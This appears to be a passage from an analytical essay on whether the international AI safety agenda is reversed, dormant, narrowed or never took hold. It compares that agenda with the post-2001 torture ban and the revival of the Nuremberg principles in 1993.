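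Scholars of international organizations use more exact terms. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, classified international economic organizations since 1950 and found about 52% alive, 10% essentially dead and nearly 38% "zombies", which still exist but do little. In a later policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray compares an organization's meetings and other activities with its own past record. The same comparison can show whether an AI safety institute is working or merely exists, but not whether anyone believes in the norm it was founded to serve.

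### The torture ban after 2001

By 2000, more than 120 countries had ratified the UN convention against torture. The ban was also unusually precise because it allowed no exceptions. In 1999 the United States told the UN that "no exceptional circumstances may be invoked" to justify torture.

According to Schmidt and Sikkink (2019), in *Breaking the Ban?*, American government lawyers then argued in memos written between August 2002 and September 2003 that the Geneva Conventions did not apply to the war in Afghanistan, defined torture very narrowly, and claimed that the president could override the law. The Central Intelligence Agency held at least 119 prisoners in a secret programme, with active help from about forty governments. Meanwhile, American officials said publicly that the United States did not torture.

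In public, this looked like a dispute about application, over which prisoners the rules protected. Schmidt and Sikkink call it "covert validity contestation", because a claim that the president may authorize torture contradicts the core of a norm that allows no exceptions. This makes Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's distinction hard to apply to current events, since a government's public statements about a norm may not reveal what its lawyers have written. The memos became public only because somebody leaked them.

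Other states' reactions were also easy to misread. Dutch officials raised the treatment of prisoners at Guantanamo Bay in every bilateral discussion of human rights from August 2002 to August 2003. By 2004 many European officials were so frustrated that they avoided the subject in formal meetings. An observer that year could reasonably have concluded that America's allies had acquiesced. Over the next two years, after the press published photographs from Abu Ghraib and reported on secret prisons in eastern Europe, European institutions opened investigations. The European Union did not issue a public statement until December 2006.

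Schmidt and Sikkink looked for damage to the international norm against torture in four places: belief in its legitimacy, reactions to violations, compliance, and implementation. No state withdrew from any of the three treaties on torture or announced that the norm was dead, and more than forty others joined the UN convention after 2000. Formal objections to countries that joined with reservations became much more common. China, Iran, Syria and Cuba, among others, used the American record to deflect criticism of their own, but they condemned torture rather than defending it. Average levels of torture worldwide stayed roughly flat, but they rose in the countries that had actively helped the American programme, relative to those that had not.

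Barack Obama banned cruel treatment of detainees in 2009, as one of his first acts as president. In 2014, a reply to Kutz on the website of Ethics & International Affairs said Kutz believed the American norm was probably dead, and cited opinion polls as the best evidence. Opinion inside the United States had shifted a long way, but other governments still treated torture as wrong, so the answer depended on where people looked. McKeown's thesis was right about American opinion but was written too early to cover how other governments would act.

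### Nuremberg and the tribunal of 1993

The principle that leaders are criminally responsible for atrocities in war is a better example of a dormant norm than the torture ban. Governments never stopped talking about the torture ban, even during the years it was under attack.

An attempt to try German war criminals had already failed at Leipzig in 1921. Eric Stover called it "a debacle" in a 1990s article that the physicians' organization IPPNW keeps online. After the Second World War, the Allies tried Nazi leaders at Nuremberg and Japanese leaders in Tokyo. The UN General Assembly affirmed the Nuremberg principles in 1946 and in 1947 directed the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, to put them into words, according to the commission's *Formulation of the Nürnberg Principles*. The commission finished in 1950.

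Little happened after that. According to the United Nations' *Affirmation of the Principles of International Law*, the Assembly postponed work on a draft code of crimes until a committee had dealt with the definition of aggression, and did not return to it until 1978. ABA Journal's *1985-1994* calls Nuremberg a precedent that "for decades was never followed", because the major powers were preoccupied with the Cold War.

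Someone assessing the Nuremberg norm in 1975 would have found a text that no government had repealed, an unfinished code and no international court. That evidence is equally consistent with a dormant norm and with a one-off act by the victors that never became a norm. The second view was still respectable in 1993. *Adjudicating War Crimes in the Former Yugoslavia*, an article from that year, said that Nuremberg appeared to be "a true anomaly" that no similar tribunal had preceded or followed. This overlooks the Tokyo tribunal, but it shows how isolated the precedent seemed. The article nevertheless urged the UN to prosecute.

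The Security Council set up a commission to investigate war crimes in the former Yugoslavia in October 1992 and a tribunal in May 1993. The Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Influence of the Nuremberg Trial on International Criminal Law* attributes the revival to public shock at the atrocities in Yugoslavia and Rwanda, and to the end of the Cold War, which had paralysed the UN. The Rwandan genocide came a year after the Yugoslavia tribunal, so it can explain only the later courts. The rest of the explanation is convincing, since earlier atrocities had also shocked people but the great powers had not been able to agree on a response. Once they could agree, the Council's members had the written principles to build on.

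Historians can call the norm dormant because they know it was later revived. This makes Nuremberg a favorable example, since other principles that governments affirmed and then ignored are easier to forget when no tribunal has applied them. The revival was not permanent either, as Zimmermann and colleagues include the duty to prosecute, now part of the International Criminal Court, among their contested norms.

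### Published verdicts on the AI case

Commentators began judging the safety agenda within days of the Paris summit. In RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025), Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet called the summit a setback but wrote that "new Springs may be around the corner". They cited technical progress at the side events and the EU's draft code of practice for general-purpose models. They also thought Britain's refusal to sign the summit declaration, and its continued spending on its safety institute, might show that it was willing to defend what Bletchley had begun. Their model was a 1955 conference in Geneva, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War shared knowledge about civilian nuclear power and helped to open a lasting diplomatic forum.

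The EU's code has borne out some of that hope. The reading of Britain was generous even then, and it looks less plausible now that Britain has endorsed the still weaker New Delhi declaration. The word "winter" also implies that the agenda will recover by itself. Campos and Touzet named things that might help it recover, but they didn't say what evidence would show that it won't.

In *The Paris Summit: Au Revoir, global AI Safety?*, a commentary for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, Torchio (2025) argued that competition between the United States and China was pushing governments away from safety, and that the two refusals to sign revealed a crisis of multilateralism. She left open whether the safety agenda was over, writing that the outcome was "yet to be seen", and still considered the summits the best hope for international coordination. The main weakness of her argument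 is that the refusals to sign are poor evidence about the norm itself.

A year later, Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington was more definite. She wrote that the world of Bletchley "has vanished" and that the summits are "now organized around growth and competition". She based this on the wording of the New Delhi declaration, the speeches there and the money that governments announced, and her account of where the summits ended up is hard to fault. She is less reliable on how they changed, because she describes Seoul as already moving beyond frontier laboratories, although its ministers wrote the most detailed passage on severe risks of any summit. Also, a government can stop discussing a danger at summits while its officials keep working on it at home.

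These commentators disagree partly because they looked at different evidence. Campos and Touzet gave most weight to institutions and research, Torchio to signatures, and Bologa to official language. Each could have read that evidence correctly and still misjudged the norm.

### What each diagnosis predicts

The table lists the evidence to expect under each diagnosis. It also includes the possibility that the norm never took hold and governments had only signed some texts, which is easy to overlook when the norm is described as dormant.

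| Evidence | Reversal | Dormancy | Narrowing | Never took hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official language | Officials deny the duty or assert the opposite one | Officials stop mentioning the duty but do not contradict earlier texts | Officials go on naming some dangers and drop others | Officials used the words at international meetings and seldom at home, even at the peak |
| Reasons given for departures | They attack the norm itself | They plead special circumstances or bad timing, if anyone asks | They defend the part that remains and call the rest speculative or somebody else's job | Officials give none, and other governments never expected any |
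| Institutions | Governments close them or give them an opposing task | They keep their staff and knowledge but do less than before | They stay busy on the remaining dangers and end other work | They never had much money or authority, or always served another purpose |
| Conduct | Governments stop managing the risk and discourage others from doing so | Some routine work continues, with no new duties | Governments act on some dangers and neglect others | Conduct was much the same before and after governments signed |
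| Response to a shock | Governments hold to their rejection or respond on other grounds | Governments return to the old texts and institutions and cite the old duty | Governments respond firmly to a danger they kept and weakly to one they dropped | Governments improvise and cite no earlier commitment |

A country may not fit one column throughout, and different countries may fit different columns. After 2001 the United States came close to reversing the torture ban within its own government, while much of Europe defended it. An average over all the signatories would be misleading for a norm that depends on two critical states.

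A dormant norm and one that never took hold look most alike during a quiet period, as Nuremberg shows. One way to tell them apart is to check whether the norm, at its peak, led governments to do anything they would not have done anyway. The other is to wait for a shock and see whether the norm revives. But governments also respond to shocks out of self-interest, so a burst of activity counts as a revival only if officials justify it by a duty they had accepted before. The shock must also involve the same danger as the duty being tested. A wave of cyberattacks would test whether governments still accept a duty to prevent misuse, but would reveal much less about whether they accept one to prevent loss of control.

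Anyone who calls a norm dormant should say what would prove them wrong, because otherwise any period of silence could count as dormancy. A reasonable test is whether governments still fail to invoke the norm after a shock of the right kind, when the critical states are able to cooperate. Their ability to cooperate matters because the Cold War kept the Nuremberg principles out of use for some forty years, through many atrocities that would otherwise have counted as tests.
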